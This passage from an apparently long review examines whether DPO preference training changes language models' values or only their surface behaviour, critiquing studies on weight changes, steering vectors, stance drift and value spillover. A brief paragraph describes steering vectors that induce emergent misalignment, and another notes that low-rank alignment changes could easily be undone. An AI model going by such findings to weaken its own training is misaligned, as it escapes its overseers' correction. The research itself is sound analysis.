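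The changed weights lay in nearly every layer and every weight matrix. The changes were also far from low-rank. In Tülu 3 8B, the matrices of weight changes had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank. This doesn't necessarily contradict *D-STEER*, because a weight change of full rank can still produce shifts that are nearly parallel. For example, in a network with two activations, a change that adds a tenth of each activation to itself has full rank. If one prompt gives the activations (10, 0.5) and another gives (10, −0.3), the shifts are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.03). These point almost the same way because the two prompts' activations were already nearly parallel. The rank of a weight change therefore doesn't determine the rank of the resulting shifts, or vice versa.

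Training only the few weights that DPO changes can also be enough to reproduce the whole model. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model matched the first in 94% of its weights, and in all of them at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

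However, sparse change does not seem to be a property of the DPO loss. In Zephyr 7B, whose DPO data the researchers class as unlike the model's own output, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. They conclude that weights stay the same mainly when the training data resembles what the model already writes. This limits what we can infer about values from the Tülu figures, because the chosen answers in the hen model's pairs defend a position the model seldom takes, and DPO might then change far more of the network. In a test with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it, which counts against Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty keeps DPO's changes small.

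### Transferring the change into the original model

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the Instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base model, one layer at a time, using 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. Chaudhury then measured how much the chosen answer's log-probability rose relative to the rejected one's. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. At one of these layers, keeping only the four largest components of the tuned activations gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized and low-rank.

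The study is weak evidence for a claim about DPO. It describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, but a figure caption labels the same transfer as DPO, so the comparison cannot isolate DPO's contribution. The four components also come from the tuned model's activations, not from the difference between the two models, so they could describe what matters most at that layer in both.

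A strong effect in a middle layer also doesn't show that training changed that layer, because the activations at any layer carry the results of every earlier layer. To find which layers mattered, Chaudhury ran a regression that predicts the effect from the distance between the two models' activations. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance there went with a smaller effect. Chaudhury does not explain this result. The preprint covers only one pair of models, as Chaudhury acknowledges, and lists no journal or conference.

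Other researchers have tried to replace DPO with a small intervention. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) describes a method that needs no training and extracts a steering vector from as few as a hundred preference pairs. The steered models did at least as well as versions trained with DPO. Those comparisons covered mathematical reasoning and programming, according to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, a preprint by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026). In that preprint, Zhang and colleagues froze the base model and trained controllers with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, which adjust the activations at a few places in the network. The controllers were competitive with released DPO models on film-review sentiment, summarization, and questions where the supplied evidence conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining.

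These successes show that a small change can achieve something DPO also achieves, but not that DPO achieves it the same way, since different computations can produce the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues examined the mechanism directly by silencing one component of a network at a time and recording whether the preferred behaviour became more or less likely. Some components promoted the behaviour and others suppressed it. They write that DPO "substantially reorganizes" these effects and can weaken the suppression without removing it. The suppressing components may therefore survive, as the surface-only claim predicts, but a wide reorganization involves more than adding one vector.

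How well a single direction works also depends on what the model is being taught. Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train small adapters that change a model's attention layers, so that their effect can vary with the prompt. For 150 concepts across six models, they compared the average shift the adapters produced with a fixed steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed fairly well for broad changes such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes such as how the model frames an argument. The researchers point out that poor agreement with one vector doesn't prove that no other vector would work. Still, a model's position on caging hens shows mostly in how it argues, the kind of change for which the fixed vectors matched the adapters least well.

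### Style, honesty and the output layer

If preference training does work along a few directions, it matters what those directions represent. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied this in a preprint, *The Anatomy of Alignment*, using sparse autoencoders. These break a network's activations into a large set of features, many with recognizable meanings and only a few active at a time. The researchers froze two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained an adapter that could only turn these features up or down at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

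An automated classifier then used the features' descriptions to label some as alignment features, which represent concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty, and others as style features, such as lists, punctuation and formatting. The adapter cut the alignment features' share of all active features by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. The style features' share more than doubled in the smaller model and more than tripled in the larger one.

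Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time and measured the loss to see which ones the training objective depended on.

| Model | Adapter intact | Alignment features off | Style features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

The adapter lowered its loss mainly through style. This fits the idea that preference training mostly changes how a model expresses itself, but the adapters were poor stand-ins for ordinary preference training. The larger model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 35% to 0.2%. An ordinary SimPO version of the same model scored 78% on the mathematics test. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter drove style features to extremes. The classifier also agreed only moderately with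 human labels. Finally, UltraFeedback consists of general requests, and if its chosen and rejected answers seldom differ in values, using honesty features would do little to lower the loss.

The study also provides little evidence that DPO's change is a single direction. The adapter adjusted an average of 95 features at each word piece in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one, and which ones it adjusted depended on the input. Fixed steering vectors lowered the loss clearly less than the adapter did.

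Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) looked at the output layer instead in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a peer-reviewed paper from the language-processing conference NAACL. They call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by restyling its choice of words, without changing how it processes the text. To measure it, they froze everything except the output layer in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, then trained that layer to imitate the word probabilities of Llama 2's chat models. *D-STEER* assumes the reverse, that the output embeddings stay fixed and the hidden states move.

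| | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| School mathematics, 13B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity, 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer also removed every unsafe answer on a test of harmful requests. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The largest differences between the base and chat models came in roughly the first ten word pieces of an answer. The output layer could imitate these almost perfectly, but later differences were harder to capture. In one example, the altered base model set out an arithmetic problem about pastries step by step, as the chat model did, but added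 the numbers incorrectly.

These results describe chat training as a whole, and Llama 2's chat models went through SFT and RLHF rather than DPO. Still, the results support part of the surface-only claim. The base model's last hidden state must already have separated harmful requests from harmless ones, because a new output layer was enough to make it refuse. Chen, Perin and colleagues measured how much of the chat model's behaviour a new output layer could produce, but the chat model itself may produce that behaviour differently. A change confined to the output layer is also not necessarily small, since that layer has about 131 million weights in the 7B model.

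### From low rank to shallow

Even if later work confirms that DPO's shifts lie along one direction, most of what the model learns could be in how far it moves along that direction for each prompt. Raina and colleagues write the shift for a prompt x as α(x) times a common vector, where the number α(x) may vary between prompts. Such shifts have rank one whatever the values of α(x). If the common vector leads to refusal, a well-trained model needs a large α for a request to build a bomb and a small one for a request to bake a cake. To set α correctly, the network has to understand the request, including its likely consequences. Cosines and singular values don't measure how well it does this, because cosines ignore a shift's length and singular values summarize all prompts together.

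Rank is also a poor guide to how much a change affects a model's values. If the hen model ranks outcomes by their benefits to shoppers plus k times their benefits to hens, raising k from 0.1 to 10 alters a single number but could reverse the model's choice in thousands of cases, from farm policy to school menus. This would be a deep change if "underlying" values are a stable ranking of outcomes. By contrast, teaching a model American spelling involves many separate pairs of words, such as "colour" and "color" or "plough" and "plow". By the reasoning in *D-STEER*, each pair has its own direction, so the change could have a high rank and still leave the model's values unchanged.

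Experiments also provide evidence that simple shifts can have wide effects. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors taken from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's can induce it. Some of these vectors used only the few directions in which the difference varied most. If a simple vector can make a model worse across many subjects, then DPO's effect could resemble a vector without being superficial.

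Low rank would matter more if the surface-only claim were about the model's internal machinery. If one vector accounts for nearly all of DPO's effect, most of the earlier computation has probably survived, and someone with access to the activations could easily undo the change. That is a reason to worry about how secure the training is, but it isn't evidence about how the model behaves when nobody interferes with it.

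These studies measured hidden states, weights, features, and the probability or quality of answers, not belief. Raina and colleagues recommend that future training "enforce stable beliefs across prompts, paraphrases, and counterfactuals". Measuring that stability would be a reasonable way to test for something like belief, but they did not measure how stable Llama 2's positions were before or after DPO. They also did not apply their rank test to any form of training that they would accept as changing a model's beliefs. If a model trained on thousands of documents about how hens suffer also shifted mainly along one direction, the test could not distinguish a change in belief from a change in behavior.

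## Controlled experiments: do preference pairs change a model's stances?

Studies of neurons and hidden states show how DPO alters a network, but not which positions the trained model takes. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during SFT and then during preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They concluded that SFT generally sets a model's values and that preference training on popular datasets seldom changes them. But when they built preference pairs whose two answers took opposite sides, DPO changed the models' stances substantially, so much of the stability they saw with popular datasets came from the data.

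### Following a stance through training

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase them as questions, sorted them by subject and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

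Let v_t(T, s) be the average probability of stance s on topic T at checkpoint t. The drift magnitude between two checkpoints is

M = v_t′(T, s) − v_t(T, s).

If the hen model supported a cage ban in 20% of its answers before DPO and 50% afterwards, its drift magnitude for support would be 0.30. The magnitudes for the three stances add up to zero, apart from rounding, because any probability that one stance gains must come from the others.

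Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest level. A low drift time usually means the change came early, but it can also mean that almost nothing changed, since the starting level may already lie inside that interval.

### Fine-tuning came first and moved quickly

The researchers used SFT to train four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. After training on WildChat, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

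These results match the data. GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political positions.

However, "neutral" answers include both refusals and balanced discussions. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the shift toward neutrality may therefore come from the model learning to avoid questions about immigration, which reveals little about any view it would express if it answered. This matters for the later experiments because moving a model from refusal to a position is different from reversing a position it already took.

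### Ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. The table gives their UltraFeedback results for three topics, listing the change in support and then the change in opposition.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
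| Abortion | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.11, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.18, −0.01 |
| Climate action | 0.20, −0.01 | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.27, −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes most of these numbers, but not all. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. In a later experiment, they call a SimPO shift of 0.15 "modest".

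They also write that DPO caused slightly more change than PPO and SimPO. That holds for abortion, the topic they plot, where DPO reduced neutral answers by 0.13 and SimPO by 0.10. On climate action, however, DPO caused the least change. DPO also tended to increase opposition on immigration and climate, while PPO and SimPO increased support. All three methods used the same dataset, so the data alone did not determine the direction of these smaller shifts.

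### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. They measured the value gap between the two answers by having GPT-4o estimate how likely each was to express support, neutrality or opposition, then taking the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose both answers in a pair favor a cage ban, but the chosen one is better organized. If their probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), the distance is 0.14. If the rejected answer opposes the ban instead, with probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.9), the distance is 1.27, close to the maximum of √2 (about 1.41). In most relevant pairs from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues, the distance was small, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

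When both answers in a pair favor the hens, the DPO loss rewards making one pro-hen answer more likely relative to the other, which puts little pressure on the model to change its stance. The preference is about organization, and the model can learn it fully while keeping the stance it had after SFT. As with Olmo 3's DPO stage, a small shift in stance is therefore poor evidence that DPO cannot change values.

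A dataset can still have a larger gap on a value that nobody checked. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared the SFT and DPO versions of three open models on moral dilemmas. DPO moved the reasoning of the two OLMo 2 models modestly toward rules and duties, but moved the smaller Instella 3B's toward consequences. In all three, it strengthened the preference for saving the larger group, which rose on the study's scale from 0.59 to 0.65 in OLMo 2 13B and from 0.50 to 0.62 in Instella. The paper suggests that the preference data may favor saving more people, but it did not test this by changing the data.

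### Pairs that take opposite sides

To widen the gap, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two standard datasets. For each prompt, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer that strongly supported a position and one that strongly opposed it. They then made two versions of the dataset with the same prompts and answers, one with the supporting answers labeled as chosen and the other with the opposing answers labeled as chosen.

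DPO on synthetic pairs that favored pro-immigration answers raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on UltraFeedback. With batches of 32 and three passes through the data, the synthetic run took about 890 updates, while the UltraFeedback run took about 5,700. Both runs used the same loss, β and learning rate, so DPO itself does not explain why the change on UltraFeedback was so small.

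The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the value gap, because every synthetic pair was also about one of the tested topics. In UltraFeedback, the few pairs about immigration are mixed with many thousands about other things. The cause would lie in the data whether the value gap or the concentration of topics explained the result. A cleaner test would mix ordinary pairs in with the synthetic ones, or keep the prompts fixed and vary only how strongly the two answers disagree.

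When the chosen answers opposed immigration, opposition rose by 0.46. The main text labels this a change in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06. The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans toward, but moves the model only part of the way toward a stance it doesn't lean toward. Their appendix supports this conclusion better for one model than for the other. The table shows how far each model moved toward the chosen side after SFT on WildChat, with averages calculated from the appendix.

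| Topic | Llama-3-3B, support chosen | Llama-3-3B, opposition chosen | Qwen3-4B, support chosen | Qwen3-4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Climate action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

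On average, Qwen3-4B moved about half as far toward opposition as toward support, which fits the researchers' account. Llama-3-3B moved slightly further toward opposition, and its shift was larger in that direction on six of the 11 topics. Climate action is a better counterexample to the account than the death penalty, which doesn't count because the models appear to have leaned against it already. Llama's support for climate action fell by 0.40 and its opposition rose by 0.57, so it must have supported climate action in at least 40% of its answers before DPO and opposed it in at least 57% afterwards. By the same reasoning, opposition became its majority stance on gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights.

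On immigration and abortion, by contrast, most of Llama's new opposition came from answers that had been neutral. On abortion, neutral answers fell by 0.85 and supporting ones by only 0.05. DPO gave the model a position on issues where it had mostly avoided taking one, which is a weaker test of the surface-only claim than overturning an established view. On climate action, Qwen3-4B moved away from the rejected position mostly without adopting the chosen one. Its support fell by 0.37, while neutral answers rose by 0.28.

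Some topic labels make the results harder to interpret. On "family and relationship values", the opposing answers defended traditional families and the supporting answers defended diverse ones. But GPT-4o judged only whether an answer supported or opposed "family and relationship values", so it could easily have counted a defence of traditional families as support. This may be why training Llama on the opposing answers increased both its measured opposition (by 0.20) and its measured support (by 0.18).

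### Why some stances moved only partway

The researchers attribute the partial shifts to DPO's gradient, which they argue is strongest when the reference model already assigns the chosen answer a high probability. This does not follow from the loss, which weights every pair equally when training begins. The reweighting formula explains the results more simply, since it predicts partial shifts for stances that start out rare.

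Their remark about β has a similar problem. They write that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to its reference model and a larger one allows bigger shifts. The objective implies the opposite, since β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in their own account of PPO a large β limits drift. They report that varying β in DPO produced the pattern they describe. If that result is right, it reflects how the training runs behaved, not the solution the loss is meant to reach.

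### DPO, PPO and SimPO compared

The three methods gave very different results on the synthetic pairs. These averages, again calculated from the appendix, cover all 11 topics for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Shift toward support, support chosen | Shift toward opposition, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but DPO's loss is derived from the same KL-penalized objective, and they set the penalty lower for PPO (0.05) than for DPO (0.1). They attribute SimPO's modest shifts to its target margin, beyond which further change reduces the loss very little. Varying the margin made little difference, however, so the results only weakly support this explanation.

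The difference in learning rates may matter more. DPO ran at 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate used for PPO and SimPO. Each rate follows recommendations for its method, so the experiment reasonably compares common recipes, but it cannot show that DPO's loss changes stances more than the others would at the same rate. The DPO rate was also ten times the peak rate in the repeat of Olmo 3's training described earlier, so DPO at a lower rate on the same pairs might have changed the models' stances less.

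PPO sometimes changed stances too. In the appendix's tests of Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after SFT on Alpaca, PPO cut support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.53 when opposing answers were chosen, and raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. On eight of the 11 topics, it moved the model further toward opposition than DPO did. PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes during training, so it may have had more one-sided answers to reinforce in models that Alpaca had taught to take sides.

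However, the appendix tables for the two Alpaca models contain an obvious error. They list the same 198 drift magnitudes, to two decimal places, although the drift times differ. Two different networks would not produce identical magnitudes, so at least one set is probably misplaced. Until the researchers correct the tables, the claim that PPO preserves stances rests on the WildChat models, and the source of the evidence against it is uncertain.

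### From training pairs to other kinds of question

In *Value Drifts*, the models' new stances carried over to open-ended test questions that differed from the training prompts. But the preference pairs and test questions covered the same 11 topics, so it is unclear whether a model trained on immigration would change its answers about crime. It is also unclear whether the model would act on its new position when nobody asked for an opinion.

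*Histoires Morales* (2025) used DPO to make a language model prefer either moral or immoral actions in short French stories. Training on only 84 examples had an effect, and with 840 the model preferred the intended kind of action, moral or immoral, almost every time. The test measured preference by comparing the perplexity of the two actions. DPO directly trains a similar comparison of probabilities, so the result does not show how the model would answer a request for moral advice.

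This result qualifies Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO seldom reverses a model's ranking of two texts. If DPO changed the model's preference in both directions, it must have reversed many rankings in at least one of them. The actions are probably short enough that the reference model gives both similar probabilities, in which case a small drop in the loss would reverse their order.

A model trained on "agree" and "disagree" could learn to use one of those words more often without changing its views. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tried to avoid this when using DPO to push multilingual models to the left or right. Each pair contained both agreement and disagreement, so that the model had to learn from the meaning of a political statement instead of the expected form of the answer. The 20,000 English training examples for each side came from party manifestos.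 The researchers tested the models in English and other languages, using fixed-choice and open-ended tasks. A shift that appeared only in the fixed-choice answers would suggest that the model had learned a response habit.

Personal advice is a harder test, because the user doesn't ask for a political opinion. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models on the survey answers of different social groups, using SFT or DPO, and then gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In two cases the paper describes in detail, the Democrat-aligned and Republican-aligned models argued opposite sides of a personal dispute. Each model's position matched its training data on the most closely related survey question.

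Positions learned from survey questions can therefore affect advice about someone's private life. These two cases don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them from 200 posts based on how much the two models differed in validating the poster. Both training sets also contained the same related question, with opposite answers marked as chosen, so the cases are better evidence of transfer to a new format than to a new topic.

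Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, also tested free-form advice. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values and generated 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. For each value, they ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen advice expressed that value and the rejected advice did not. They trained only a small adapter and left the original network frozen.

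They then tried to match the model's advice to 152 value profiles, chosen for diversity from questionnaires that 959 people in the United States had completed. The adapters worked best when the prompt also named the values most relevant to the person and the question. This combination outperformed giving the model a person's full profile or demographic details. Self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power, were the hardest to strengthen.

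DPO can thus influence which considerations a model stresses when no answer is plainly correct. But the best results depended partly on instructions in the prompt, so they do not show that the adapter alone gave the model a stable set of priorities. Because training left the original network's weights frozen, removing the adapter also restores the original model.

### Topics left out of training

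A more direct test of breadth leaves a whole subject out of the training data. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) fine-tuned one model on preferences built from mainly Democratic feedback and another on preferences built from mainly Republican feedback. For each of four issue domains, the researchers trained a new pair of models on the other three and tested them only on the one left out. They measured whether the model trained on Democratic feedback chose answers that were relatively more popular with Democrats than the other model's answers.

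Qwen kept about two-thirds of its original political gap under one prompt format and more than four-fifths under another. For Mistral, the shift carried over reliably mainly to economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS models also diverged on domains missing from the preference data, but the direction of the difference depended more on the domain and prompt format. The Qwen results count against the idea that preference data can change only the positions it covers. How broadly the shift spreads depends on the model, so a finding from one family may not hold for another. The test used answer choices, so it doesn't show whether the models would argue for the same positions in their own words.

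In experiments, SFT on narrower data produces similar transfer. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The models' answers shifted in the same direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while their answers to a control question about jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The shift also appeared when the models had to choose between options A and B, so it did not depend on another model's judgement of their politics.

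When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without changing its weights, its answers moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but less far. The original model must already have associated views on economics with views on other subjects. Fine-tuning strengthened that existing pattern, so wide transfer does not necessarily mean that training built a new outlook. Rewriting the training answers in an ordinary assistant's tone, with the same content, weakened the shift, so some of the transfer seems to have depended on the answers' academic voice as well as their politics.

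Some evidence also suggests that a model's stances on different topics depend partly on the same neurons. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used SFT to move four models to the left or right on one topic at a time. About 4% of neurons had different activations in the left-leaning and right-leaning versions on all six topics. When the researchers copied these neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original, its answers moved to the right across topics. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

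Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spillover. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure of unwanted change on other topics fell by about a third, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. (The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, which matches the absolute difference between the two scores.) Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help. Most of the spillover remained, so these neurons cannot be the only route by which a political stance spreads.

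Both of these studies used SFT, so they do not show that DPO would spread a stance as widely. If DPO changed the same shared neurons, training on pairs about one political issue could shift a model's answers on others. But if the chosen and rejected answers differed only in their position on that issue, the loss would push the model less toward the rest of an ideology.

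## Controlled experiments: does training on one value move the others?

When training on one political issue shifts a model's answers on others, the model probably connected those issues already. Such connections may also underlie the values a model expresses. For example, a model that becomes more honest might also become blunter if the two habits are linked in the network. DPO could strengthen some values and weaken others without changing these links, or it could change the links themselves. Similarly, it could move a few outcomes up a model's ranking or reorder the whole ranking.

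### Forty-nine values, one at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu and colleagues trained models on single values and measured how the others changed. They took 66 values from the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Most are habits, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, admitting uncertainty or avoiding padding, and few resemble the political positions in *Value Drifts*.

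The researchers used four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model with 19,748 examples that a language model had classified as touching none of the 66 values. They then ran DPO separately for each of 49 values, leaving out the other 17 because they had too few suitable preference pairs. Each run was short, with 4,000 pairs and 250 updates. In every pair, one answer was clearly closer to the value than the other. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary pairs on political topics lack this gap.

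The researchers examined 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues, and 82% of the pairs clearly favored one answer on at least one of the 66 values. Standard preference data can therefore reward candour or brevity even if it contains little about immigration.

To test the trained models, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions. In one, a gardener wants a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. One possible action is to answer confidently and add that there is no need to consult local experts. A language model judged how well each response fitted each value. A value's alignment score, from 0 to 1, is the average of these judgments over all scenarios involving that value.

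If a is the score for some value before training and a′ the score afterwards, the generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when alignment rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a when it falls.

Suppose the hen model's alignment with honesty rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Training closed half of the 0.6 gap to 1, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25. The score can make small changes look large, since a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also gives 0.5.

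Training moved the target value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and whether the researchers used DPO or SFT.

| Measure | Trained value, average change | Other values, average size of change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization score | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.79 |
| Plain difference in alignment | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

On average, the 65 other values moved more than half as far as the trained one. Liu and colleagues call the training targeted because the other values moved less. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the other values' movement. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios, so random variation should produce average changes of only 0.02 or 0.03.

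However, the test itself creates some spillover. An action that serves one of the two values in a scenario usually goes against the other, so no training could raise all 66 scores at once. The scores measure which values a model prioritizes, so a value's score can fall even if the model gives it no less weight in other situations.

### Predicting the spillover

If a model already represents two values along related directions, training it on one with DPO could also move the other. Suppose that before DPO, the hen model's direction for concern about hens has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its direction for concern about fish and −0.3 with its direction for saving money. If DPO moves the activations one unit along the hen direction, they also move 0.6 units along the fish direction and 0.3 units against the money direction, even if no training pair mentioned fish or money.

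Liu and colleagues tested whether similarities of this kind predict spillover. For each pair of values, they compared a similarity measured before single-value training with the generalization score after it, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Similarities between written descriptions of the values barely predicted generalization (ρ = 0.05). Similarities based on the model's activations while it applied the values predicted it much better, with ρ = 0.45 for the best methods. The researchers put the highest possible score at about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

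This is evidence that DPO's effects partly follow relations the model already has, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained. The researchers also tested a separate text-embedding model that had no access to the trained model's activations. When they gave it examples of answers for and against each value, its predictions improved substantially but remained worse than the activation-based ones. Some of the predictive power therefore comes from similarities visible in the text itself, so the relations may be less internal to the model than they appear.

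DPO produced a similar pattern of spillover across models. The full sets of generalization scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between DPO runs on different models, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO and SFT runs. The correlation between the two methods was no higher when they started from the same base model. Which values moved therefore depended more on the training recipe than on the model. The DPO runs all used the same preference pairs, while the SFT runs used synthetic answers written for the purpose, so the difference could come from the data or the method.

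Some values may also rise after almost any DPO run because chosen answers tend to be better in general. The runs would then look alike even if the values had no special relation to each other. A run on randomly chosen pairs would show how large this common effect is, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

### Do models share a map of values?

The similarities between a model's 66 persona vectors show which values lie close together. Liu and colleagues compared eight sets of these similarities, one for each combination of four models and two training methods, and found an average correlation of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.75. They describe this as initial evidence that different models share a value space.

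The researchers did not compare one model's map before and after DPO, so the result does not prove that DPO leaves the map unchanged. Each combination has dozens of separately trained models but only one map, and a caption attributes the maps to the base models, so they seem to describe the models before single-value training. Even if the maps described trained models, they could agree because DPO had changed all the models in the same way.

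The changes in direction that Sinha and colleagues found after DPO also do not show whether it rearranges the map. If training rotated every value's direction together, each direction would change but the angles between them would not. The map would stay the same, even though a probe fitted to the old model could fail. To find out, researchers would have to compute all the similarities in one model before and after DPO, and compare the difference with what an equally long SFT run produces.

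The maps from different models are also less alike than the correlations suggest. Liu and colleagues extended the method to 266 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations, and sorted them into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. The maps from an Olmo and a Qwen model correlated at 0.82, so they largely matched on which values are neighbours. But when the researchers built the four groups separately from each model, the overlap was modest, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping.

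How a model relates values to one another before training may also affect how well DPO's changes hold. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, after measuring how similar the persona vectors in each set were. They then put a reply that violated the trained values into the conversation, had the user say "Tell me more", and recorded how often the model returned to those values. Models returned more often when the persona vectors in their set were more similar (ρ = 0.43), while similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant relation to how often they returned. DPO may therefore produce a more robust change when the model already represents the trained values similarly, although a correlation cannot show that this similarity is the cause.

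### Spillover in free writing

Liu and colleagues measured this spillover in scenarios designed to set values against each other. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues looked for it in ordinary writing. They used DPO to train eight models on 15 values, one value at a time, with pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value. Each model then wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, and another model listed the values it found in them. For each kind of model, the table gives the lowest and highest percentage of texts that expressed the intended value.

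| Starting models | No intervention | System prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.4–10.5 | 18.7–27.4 |
| Five models after SFT or full chat training | 2.7–3.0 | 16.2–53.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 21.5–56.4 |

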